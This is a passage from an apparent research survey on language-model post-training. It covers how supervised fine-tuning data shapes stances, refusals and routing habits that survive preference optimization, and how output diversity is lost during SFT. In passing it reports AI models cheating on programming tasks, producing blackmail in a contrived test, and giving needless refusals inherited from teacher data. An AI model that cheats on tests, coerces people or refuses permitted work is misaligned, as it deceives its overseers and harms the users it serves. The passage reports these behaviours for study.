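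The weighting probably explains part of the difference. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes several studies in which a weighted combination of the two objectives consistently beat either one alone. It also finds that SFT followed by reinforcement learning remains common when a reliable reward model is available, and typically gives the highest reported performance. For preference optimization, the large gains from alternation therefore need to be replicated with stronger preference data and a judge less likely to favor the style of the SFT examples.

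## Which effects of the fine-tuning data survive preference optimization?

Some habits from the SFT data survive preference optimization almost unchanged, while others soon disappear. A habit may survive because the chosen and rejected responses both show it, so the comparisons contain no information about it. It may also survive because the SFT model so rarely responds in any other way that training has no alternative to reinforce. Better comparisons can fix the first problem, but the second may need different SFT data or responses from another model.

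### Tracking a model's opinions through training

The most direct evidence comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who measured the opinions that models express during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. They started from PRISM, a collection of prompts from people in 75 countries, and kept questions that call for a judgment, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Their test set has 550 prompts, 50 on each of 11 topics.

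At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral toward or opposing the topic. The model's stance on a topic was the average of GPT-4o's probabilities for those labels across all answers on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

Let $v_t(s)$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on a topic at checkpoint $t$. The drift magnitude between checkpoints $t$ and $t'$ is

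$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

The magnitudes for support, neutral and oppose add up to zero, apart from rounding, because a rise in one stance must come from the others. Drift time is the fraction of training steps a stance takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A low drift time means that the change came early, whatever its size.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers by 0.38, and most of that change came within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

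These shifts match the stances in the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, which generated the responses. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the opinions models learn from them are a side effect.

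### Were the later changes really minimal?

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They conclude that preference optimization causes "minimal to no value drift". The table gives their drift magnitudes for UltraFeedback.

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
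| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Immigration | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Climate change | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

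Only some of these changes are "minimal". SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, compared with 0.01 for DPO. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, more than the 0.15 that Bhatia and colleagues report as an effect of Alpaca. DPO changed support little, but it caused a shift of about 0.10 from neutral to opposition on both topics. With only 50 questions per topic, changes of a few hundredths could be noise, but changes of 0.2 probably aren't. Bhatia and colleagues take the drift times, most of which were below 0.5, as further evidence of stability. But a low drift time doesn't rule out a large change, since WildChat's large effect during SFT had a drift time of only 0.09.

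The evidence therefore supports the weaker conclusion that preference optimization on these datasets usually left the model's stance recognizable, but could still change that stance as much as some SFT data did.

### Why ordinary comparisons say little about values

To explain the stability, Bhatia and colleagues estimated the stances of the chosen and rejected responses in both preference datasets. In most pairs, the two responses took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. The researchers call this similarity in stance a low value gap.

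In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. Suppose the reward for a response is $u + w$, where $u$ depends on its stance and $w$ on its style. If both responses take the same stance, $u$ cancels, so a reward model can't learn from such pairs which stance people prefer. The same cancellation occurs in DPO.

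Stance can still change as a side effect of style. If the learned reward treats all stances equally, the optimum from the second section gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{support})}{\pi^*(\text{neutral})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{support})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{neutral})}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{w/\beta}\mid\text{support}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{w/\beta}\mid\text{neutral}\big]}$$

where the averages cover the reference model's own responses with each stance. If supportive and neutral responses are equally well written, their odds stay the same. But suppose an SFT model is supportive 30% of the time and neutral 70%, and its supportive answers earn 0.05 more for style. With β = 0.05, the value used for PPO in these experiments, the support share at the optimum is 54%.

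This could account for the larger drifts on UltraFeedback. Its ratings reward helpfulness, and refusing to discuss a topic is rarely helpful. The neutral share fell for every topic and method in the table, as expected if training discouraged refusals. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### What happens when the comparisons do disagree

If the stances survived because the preference data carried too little information about them, comparisons between responses with clearly different values should change them. Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They labeled the supportive response as chosen in one set of runs and the opposing response as chosen in the other. The table shows how much the chosen stance gained during preference optimization in Llama-3-3B, which had already gone through SFT on WildChat.

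| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO clearly overrode the stances learned in SFT. This is strong evidence that the stances had survived ordinary preference data partly because that data provided little training signal to change them.

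Bhatia and colleagues say DPO shifted the model only partially toward opposition because the SFT model seldom opposed anything. That fits Qwen3-4B, where opposition rose by 0.16 on immigration and 0.08 on climate change, but not the Llama result on abortion, where opposition must have risen from at most 0.10 to at least 0.90. They argue that DPO's gradient is strongest when the chosen response is already likely under the reference model. But as the second section showed, no part of DPO's initial gradient shrinks because a response is rare.

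PPO changed the fine-tuned models little. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger shifts. They attribute SimPO's modest shifts to its target margin. Once the chosen response leads the rejected one by this margin, the training signal fades. But DPO's signal also fades as the gap between the responses widens, and changing SimPO's margin made little difference.

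The learning rate may explain more, because DPO's was $10^{-5}$, 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO. The experiment therefore doesn't fairly compare how easily each algorithm can change a model's values. But a high learning rate isn't enough to change those values much without informative preference pairs. With the same listed settings on UltraFeedback, DPO changed stances on immigration and climate change less than SimPO did.

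### Were there alternatives to reinforce?

The WildChat model also seems to have produced few opposing responses that training could reinforce. When DPO favored support on immigration, opposition fell by only 0.02, probably because there was little of it to remove. PPO learns from the model's own samples, which would seldom have included an opposing answer. SimPO's pairs did contain opposing answers, but SimPO raised opposition by at most 0.02 on these topics while raising support by up to 0.43. A stance that starts out rare may need more training at such a low learning rate.

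However, rarity can't explain why PPO raised support on climate change by only 0.05. DPO training toward opposition lowered support by 0.40 on the same topic, so the SFT model must have given supportive answers at least 40% of the time, and PPO had plenty of them to reinforce. The KL penalty, the low learning rate or a weak reward model must have limited the increase.

The Alpaca models were more likely to take sides than the WildChat models. DPO training toward support on immigration lowered their opposition by 0.13, so it must have been at least 0.13 beforehand. When Bhatia and colleagues trained them with PPO toward opposition, opposition rose by 0.16 to 0.54 on every topic. After SFT on WildChat, the same training never raised Llama's opposition by more than 0.14.

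This suggests that SFT data can determine whether PPO can later change a model's values. It also contradicts the general claim that PPO preserves them. But the appendix lists identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, although their drift times differ. At least one set of numbers is probably a copying error, so the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

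### A customer-support agent that kept its routing habits

Habits can also persist when the reward favors changing them. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to handle questions about a company's referral program. The agent could answer a customer in text, ask for clarification, hand the conversation to a person or return it to the general routing system.

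Stoianov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on conversations handled by GPT-5.5, after removing those whose text answer contained a suspected hallucination. They then applied GRPO with eight sampled responses per prompt. The reward came mainly from language-model judges, which checked whether the answer's claims were supported and whether it covered the verified claims in a human operator's reply. They also applied the same GRPO training to the original model without their SFT stage.

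| Training | Conversations answered in text | Responses that addressed the customer's need | Text answers flagged for hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 89.0% | 68.6% |
| SFT | 60.2% | 80.4% | 13.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 77.0% | 74.2% | 9.4% |
| GRPO only | 88.9% | 71.5% | 8.6% |

Stoianov and colleagues suggest that SFT passed on some of the teacher's routing behavior, which GRPO only partly changed. Before GRPO, the SFT model answered in text 12.1 percentage points less often than the original model. GRPO raised this rate by about 17 points in both models, leaving a gap of 11.9 points.

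The teacher may not be the main source of the model's tendency to answer in text less often, since it answered in text 70.9% of the time. An SFT model trained without the hallucination filter did so at almost the same rate, 70.5%. The filter removed only conversations that ended in flawed text answers, so other outcomes made up a larger share of the remaining data. The model trained on the filtered data also returned customers to general routing more often, in 22.9% of conversations instead of 15.2%. The filter was meant to improve accuracy, but it changed how often the model tried to answer, and that change remained after GRPO.

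Neither a KL penalty nor a lack of contrary signal easily explains this. Stoianov and colleagues turned the penalty off, and their reward gave no credit for many of the cases in which the agent avoided answering. The SFT model still answered most customers, but it may have almost always avoided answering particular prompts. If the model avoids answering a prompt 90% of the time, all eight of its sampled responses will do so in 43% of groups. At 99%, the figure is 92%. When such responses all earn the same reward, they give GRPO no learning signal.

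The training also lasted only 40 steps, and longer training might have closed the gap. Stoianov and colleagues don't report how routing changed on individual prompts. The habit was not entirely bad, since the model that had SFT before GRPO addressed the customer's need slightly more often than the one without it. The reward scored factual claims rather than human preferences, but the concern about rare responses applies equally to RLHF.

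### Refusals, style and length

Safety behavior can look much the same before and after the later stages of training. For *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The results were very close to those of the production models on unsafe responses, needless refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks. The team limits its conclusion to current Gemini models. The comparison also doesn't measure how strongly the later stages trained against any of these behaviors, so it can't show that the behaviors would survive such training.

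*Olmo 3* reports scores for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after every stage. The reinforcement learning used both verifiable rewards and scores from a language-model judge.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
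| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |

DPO improved the chat score by 9.5 points but barely changed safety, even though about 12,000 of its 200,000 prompts were about safety. The chosen responses came from a much stronger model than the rejected ones, so the pairs may have differed more in quality than in safety. Longer reinforcement learning then raised the safety score by almost 15 points, although its prompts had no separate safety category. A behavior that survives DPO can therefore still change later. The chat score fell back to its SFT level, but the model's style may still differ from the SFT model's, because different styles can earn the same win rate.

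A behavior may not survive even if no comparisons go against it. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, likelihood displacement made refusals rarer even though both responses in most pairs were refusals.

Preference optimization seems to change style and length more easily than values, because most preference pairs differ in style and length. For example, the model that Fernando and colleagues trained sequentially had largely lost the long answers of its SFT data and adopted the short, chatty style of its preference data. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would fine-tune one copy of a model on short answers and another on long answers, then train both on the same preference pairs.

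### Replacing examples works better than removing them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up by the same team, explains why deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted habit may not be enough to remove it. Gemini 3 Flash's responses sometimes expressed doubt that the year was 2026. To find the source, the team fine-tuned its base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. The doubt appeared after training on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not after training on the original responses, which came from other models.

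For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts from the Gemini-written dataset had almost no effect. Keeping them but replacing Gemini's responses with the original ones removed the doubt, even though Gemini had written the rest of the data. The team found a similar pattern for blackmail in a highly contrived test, where the important prompts involved role-play. Without the relevant examples, the model apparently inferred the behavior from the teacher's other responses, whereas the replacements taught it to do something else.

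These experiments stopped after SFT, so they don't show whether preference optimization would have removed the traits. They do support adding contrary examples instead of relying on deleting data. The effects of the two stages are also hard to separate. If a teacher acquired a habit through preference optimization, SFT on its responses can pass that habit to a model that was never trained on preference comparisons.

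### How developers choose SFT data for later stages

Developers can also design the comparisons around what the SFT model does. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents an open family of post-trained models, first found its best SFT mix by experiment, then built preference data by comparing the resulting model's responses with those of other language models. This addresses both reasons a habit might survive, because the pairs include the SFT model's actual habits and the other models can supply alternatives that it rarely produces.

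*Olmo 3* found that the same responses could be harmful as SFT data but useful in comparisons. Further SFT on responses from Qwen 3 32B made the SFT model worse, but DPO on pairs that contrasted those responses with ones from a weaker model improved it. Chosen responses with problems such as references to another developer's model were filtered out, but rejected responses were left unfiltered because a mistake there could provide a useful contrast.

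Their choice of SFT data was less forward-looking. They chose the data mix and the checkpoint largely by benchmark scores right after SFT, which selected for $Q_0$ rather than $Q_1$.

*The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) reports that SFT and DPO can "over-constrain the model" and limit its exploration during online reinforcement learning, which lowers accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta therefore pruned its SFT data. For Llama 4 Maverick, it used other Llama models to identify easy examples, removed more than half of the data and ran light SFT on the harder remainder. It pruned 95% of the SFT data for the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth. The concern is that too much SFT on easy examples leaves a model with too little diversity in its responses, which better preference comparisons alone may not restore.

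Meta doesn't report results with and without the pruning, and it also made the reinforcement learning prompts harder. The improvement could therefore come from less SFT, harder SFT examples or the harder reinforcement learning prompts. Meta's advice on DPO also conflicts with the Olmo 3 team's experience. Meta moved DPO after reinforcement learning, while the Olmo 3 team got larger gains from reinforcement learning when DPO came before it. The Olmo 3 team's DPO pairs used responses from a stronger outside model, which may have added good alternatives instead of narrowing the trained model's behavior.

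## How much output diversity is lost at the supervised stage?

SFT can remove more than half of the variety in a model's responses before preference optimization begins. How much is lost depends heavily on the training data, and some of the lost variety is just wrong answers.

Researchers used to disagree about which stage of post-training reduced output diversity. As Karouzos, Tan and Aletras recount in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), one team blamed the reward stage for less varied creative writing, another blamed DPO for less varied stories, and a third blamed SFT for less varied reasoning. An earlier study by Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to the variety of responses in instruction following. These teams used different models, tasks and training data, so their results were hard to compare.

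Karouzos and colleagues instead followed one model family, Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters each, all descended from the same base model. The Think line (reasoning models) and the Instruct line (models that answer directly) both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Six other models, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

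The 15 tasks included math, code, summarization, story writing and questions about contested values. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and removed any reasoning traces, so the results describe only the variety of final answers.

### Measuring variety in meaning, wording and logic

The main measure in the study is semantic diversity. A separate model converts each response into a vector, and responses with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For $K$ responses with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$ of length one, the diversity is

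$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

$D$ is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of responses. If all 16 responses mean the same thing, $D$ is 0. If they split evenly into two unrelated groups, $D$ is 0.53, and if 15 agree and one is unrelated, it is 0.125. The researchers also compute a Vendi score from the same similarities, which estimates the number of distinct meanings among the responses. The Vendi scores in these three examples are 1, 2 and about 1.3.

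Lexical diversity measures variety in wording. It is the number of distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the 16 responses, divided by the number expected from random draws to correct for length. Logical diversity is scored with a classifier that labels whether responses imply or contradict each other. A score near 0 means they imply each other, 1 means they are logically unrelated, and scores above 1 mean they tend to conflict.

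### The change at each stage

The table shows the average change in semantic diversity across the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Sampling temperature can't explain a loss this large, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, and the base model was only 11% less diverse at that setting than at its recommended one.

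These averages combine tasks with very different losses. SFT in the Think line removed 80% of the diversity on XSum, a news summarization task, but 45% on IFEval. In mathematics, it removed 64% on the easy GSM8K problems and 46% on harder geometry problems. Questions about values were among the worst affected. Diversity fell 75% on PRISM, the dataset that Bhatia and colleagues used to track opinions, though the measure can't show which opinions disappeared.

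RL-Zero's 93% doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because these models also improved much less than the final Think model. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can reduce diversity even on questions the model hasn't solved. After enough training, the model had solved fewer of its training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples.

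On story prompts, the final Think model's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that trained models express nearly the same content in varied words. The rise in lexical diversity may be partly an artifact, because the measure also counts repetition within a single response, and base models often repeat themselves.

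SFT can also increase one kind of diversity while reducing another, so a single diversity score can be misleading. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), SFT on human feedback about student essays made a model's teaching strategies more varied but its wording less varied. The model repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the human teachers did.

### Is the breadth of the data responsible?

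Karouzos and colleagues argue that the data affects diversity loss more than the method does. The Think and Instruct lines went through the same sequence of methods but lost diversity at different points. Their SFT datasets were similar in size, but the Think model's responses came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct model's came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If two similar teachers write all the responses, a model that imitates them well will have a narrow range of outputs.

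On this account, DPO removed little diversity from the Think line because little was left, while the Instruct line still had some to lose. The paper's summary, that broader data moves the sharpest drop to DPO, overstates this contrast. On average, the Instruct line also lost more diversity at SFT than at DPO, and DPO caused the larger loss on only six of the 15 tasks.

The Instruct line's result is also seriously confounded, because its SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of its diversity, so the figure of −38 combines a 62-point loss in the first round of SFT with a 24-point recovery in the second. DPO then removed 23 points, which left the Instruct model almost exactly as diverse as the checkpoint it had started from.

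The recovery is good evidence that SFT doesn't always narrow a model. But it doesn't show how much diversity the base model would have lost if trained directly on the Instruct data. The two datasets also differ in more than their number of teachers, since the Instruct data left out reasoning traces and added function-calling examples. A cleaner test would fine-tune two copies of the base model on the same prompts, one with responses from two teachers and the other with responses from many.

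The researchers tested whether the reasoning format itself was narrowing the answers by making the Think models skip their reasoning. Diversity stayed low on most tasks, so they conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, but their summarization results don't fully support this. When the final Think model summarized Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning doubled its diversity from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries' win rate against human-written references also fell from 38% to 13%.

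Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide stronger evidence that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's outputs. They measure the collision probability $C$, the chance that two responses to the same prompt match. If people split evenly between two answers, $C$ is 0.5. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, $C$ is 0.82, so its answers match 1.64 times as often as people's do.

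They prove that a model $q$ trained to imitate a source $p$ must satisfy

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]}$$

A model that imitates its source closely enough must therefore be about as varied as the source. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires a divergence of at most 0.01. A divergence that small is realistic for a multiple-choice answer but not for a long chat response, where small mismatches at every token add up.

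To test this, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on human answers to three opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After about 3,000 examples, all four were typically within 10% of the human level on every survey. However, smaller datasets could increase repetition. The fourth model's repetition began close to the human level on an American survey, but rose to 2.2 times that level early in training before recovering. In a separate experiment on programs written by people, two models began with more variety than people and two with less, and SFT moved all four toward the human level.

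These results support the view that a model inherits the breadth of its SFT data. But the surveys contained many people's answers to each question, while a typical chat dataset has only one response to most prompts. A chat model therefore has to learn how varied its answers to a prompt should be from the responses to other prompts. If one teacher wrote all the responses, the model will tend to learn that teacher's range of answers.

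### Are the lost responses just errors?

A model that stops making mistakes will often become less varied, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. To separate this harmless loss from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity twice for tasks with checkable answers. $D_a$ covers all 16 responses, and $D_c$ covers only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

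$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

They report that 83% of the variety lost on IFEval was among responses that followed the instructions. The share among correct answers was 57 to 64% in mathematics, and the share among working programs was 38% and less than 10% on the coding tests MBPP and HumanEval, respectively.

The MBPP figure is doubtful. From the base model to the final Think model, the published averages fall from 0.291 to 0.089 for $D_a$ and from 0.196 to 0.064 for $D_c$. The formula gives 65% with these averages and 62% with the Instruct model's, which would mean that most of the loss on MBPP was also real narrowing. A comparison of program structure fits this result better than it fits the doubtful figure. Among correct MBPP programs, the average structural difference between two solutions fell from 0.93 in the base model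 to 0.59 in the Think model and 0.69 in the Instruct model.

The base model solved few HumanEval problems, and its correct answers come mostly from the easiest ones, which may have fewer distinct solutions. If so, the HumanEval figure underestimates how much variety among correct programs a stronger base model would have lost.

Quality is harder to separate from variety when answers can't be checked, but the summarization results give some indication. The table shows the semantic diversity of summaries of CNN/DailyMail news articles and how often GPT-4.1 mini preferred the model's summary to the reference.

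| Model | Semantic diversity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.279 | 47.7% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.223 | 20.0% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.075 | 95.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 0.083 | 97.2% |

After SFT, the Instruct model's summaries were much more varied than the Think model's, but also much worse. DPO then removed most of that variety and brought the quality almost level with the Think model's. Much of the extra variety was probably in bad summaries. On Reddit posts, however, the Instruct model was both more varied after SFT and far better, with a win rate of 72% compared with the Think model's 32%.

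In story writing, losing variety can be a drawback even when each story gets better. The judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's at least 97% of the time, but semantic diversity had fallen by 63%. The judge compared stories one pair at a time, so it couldn't penalize a model for repeatedly writing much the same story.

### Does the same loss appear in other models?

In the older OLMo-2 family, the largest loss of diversity also came at SFT, at least in the 7-billion-parameter model. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured diversity by how hard it is for a language model to predict one response after reading the others, with a penalty for incoherent text. On general instructions, the score fell from 0.481 to 0.329 after SFT, then to 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounted for about three-quarters of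 the total drop.

Model size also seems to matter. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens a model is choosing between. A branching factor of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. Unless the two models were trained on very different data, the breadth of the SFT data can't be the only thing that determines which stage reduces diversity more.

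*Beyond Surface Alignment* also covers a separate set of public checkpoints that includes RLHF with PPO. SFT again caused the largest drop in story-writing diversity, and DPO and PPO then caused smaller drops of similar size. This is the most direct evidence here on learned preference rewards, but it comes from a single training pipeline.

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned models from six families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on Alpaca. They measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in words and phrases between different responses to the same prompt. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means less diversity.

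| Model | Stories, before SFT | Stories, after SFT | Short instructions, before SFT | Short instructions, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Overlap increased in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except Qwen 3 on stories, while a language-model judge rated the responses higher in all 12. Klypa and Cherednichenko explain that Qwen 3 had already had other training and still tended to reason step by step, so its responses were less varied than the other models' from the start.

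Wording clearly became less varied in this experiment, unlike in the Olmo 3 study. One likely reason for the difference is that Self-BLEU only compares responses with each other, so a base model's repetition within a single response doesn't raise its score. The experiment is good evidence that the loss isn't specific to Olmo. But five of the six models ended up with nearly the same overlap on short instructions, which could reflect the narrowness of Alpaca as much as any general effect of SFT.

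Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes for the loss of diversity. The model may ignore rare patterns in the SFT data, and it may forget some of the variety it learned in pretraining. Their evidence is indirect. They tried one modified SFT loss that gives more weight to poorly learned tokens and another meant to limit forgetting, and both led to more varied outputs than ordinary SFT did. But they prove that the second loss is equivalent to ordinary SFT with a temperature adjustment, so it could increase variety just by making the model less confident, whether or not the model forgets less.

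Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the model can still produce varied responses but rarely does. When they made a base model begin its response with a few words typical of a chat assistant, such as "Sure", its branching factor dropped sharply without any training. SFT may work partly by making such openings almost certain. If so, the base model's other responses may still be possible after SFT, but too unlikely to appear in a few samples.

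### Would the lost diversity have helped preference optimization?

None of these measurements show that a more varied SFT model would have been better after preference optimization. Klypa and Cherednichenko say that the effect on later reinforcement learning is an open question. RLHF depends on how much the rewards of a model's responses vary rather than how much their meanings vary.

In the Olmo 3 results, SFT in the Think line removed 63% of the semantic diversity on algebra problems, but pass@16 rose from 75.6% to 78.8%. Pass@16 also rose on geometry problems, from 50.3% to 59.5%. It fell clearly only on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, from 28.5% to 21.5%. So on most of the reasoning tasks, the model was at least as likely after SFT to produce a correct answer that reinforcement learning could build on.

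Sixteen samples are also likely to miss a rare response. A response with a probability of 1% has only a 15% chance of appearing among them, and a low sampling temperature usually makes it even rarer. Yet preference optimization can make such a response common if its reward is high enough. Two checkpoints with the same diversity score could therefore differ greatly in coverage.

The Instruct line entered DPO with 62% of the base model's diversity, compared with 38% for the Think line, but finished with slightly less diversity than the Think line. This comparison cannot show whether the Instruct line's extra diversity improved the final model, because the two lines also used different preference data. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same preference training to SFT checkpoints that differ mainly in diversity, then compare the quality of the final models.

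## Does keeping diversity during supervised fine-tuning improve the later stages?

In experiments on mathematics, models trained with SFT methods that preserve more output diversity have performed slightly better after reinforcement learning, usually by one or two points. There is very little evidence about preference optimization. The papers that introduced three of the main methods, GEM, SED-SFT and Proximal SFT, contain one DPO experiment in total and no RLHF with a learned reward model. The methods also change more than diversity, so it is hard to tell why they help.

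### Why ordinary SFT concentrates probability

If a dataset contained many answers to the same prompt, with 60% opening one way and 40% another, the SFT loss (usually called cross-entropy) would be lowest when the model gave those openings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With only one answer per prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains how fine-tuning reduces diversity. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training example contains the third. A gradient step changes their logits in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, so it lowers the logits of all the alternatives, including reasonable ones. For example, training on "I like coffee" also makes "tea" less likely. The increase for the example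 token fades only as its probability approaches 1.

*GIFT* (2026) presents ordinary SFT as the extreme case of a gentler method, which multiplies the base model's probability for the example token by a fixed factor and then rescales. With a factor of 10, a token that starts at 20% should end at 71%, and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. Ordinary SFT corresponds to an infinite factor, which drives the other tokens' probabilities to zero and leaves no alternatives for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

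Real models don't reach that extreme because they share parameters across prompts and train for a limited time, but repeated passes over the same data bring them closer to it. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics for about ten epochs. With ordinary SFT, the entropy of the next-token distribution dropped markedly after each epoch.

### GEM

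Adding a reward for entropy to the SFT loss, an obvious remedy, can backfire, and Li and colleagues show why. The closer a token's probability is to zero, the harder the entropy term pushes it up, and most of a model's vocabulary makes no sense at any given point. The model they trained this way inserted foreign word fragments and bits of code into its sentences. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that an entropy term raised entropy without improving pass@32.

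GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximization, protects unlikely tokens without actively promoting them. For one token, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = \sum_{y'} q(y')\log\pi_\theta(y') - \log\pi_\theta(y), \qquad q(y') \propto \pi_\theta(y')^{1/\tau}$$

Here $y$ is the example token, $y'$ runs over the whole vocabulary, and $q$ stays fixed during each gradient step. The second term is the ordinary SFT loss. The first lowers the probability of tokens that are likely under $q$. In the game, the model minimizes this loss while $q$ maximizes the first term plus $\tau$ times its own entropy. The formula above gives the best $q$ exactly, so GEM needs no second network and takes about as much compute as ordinary SFT.

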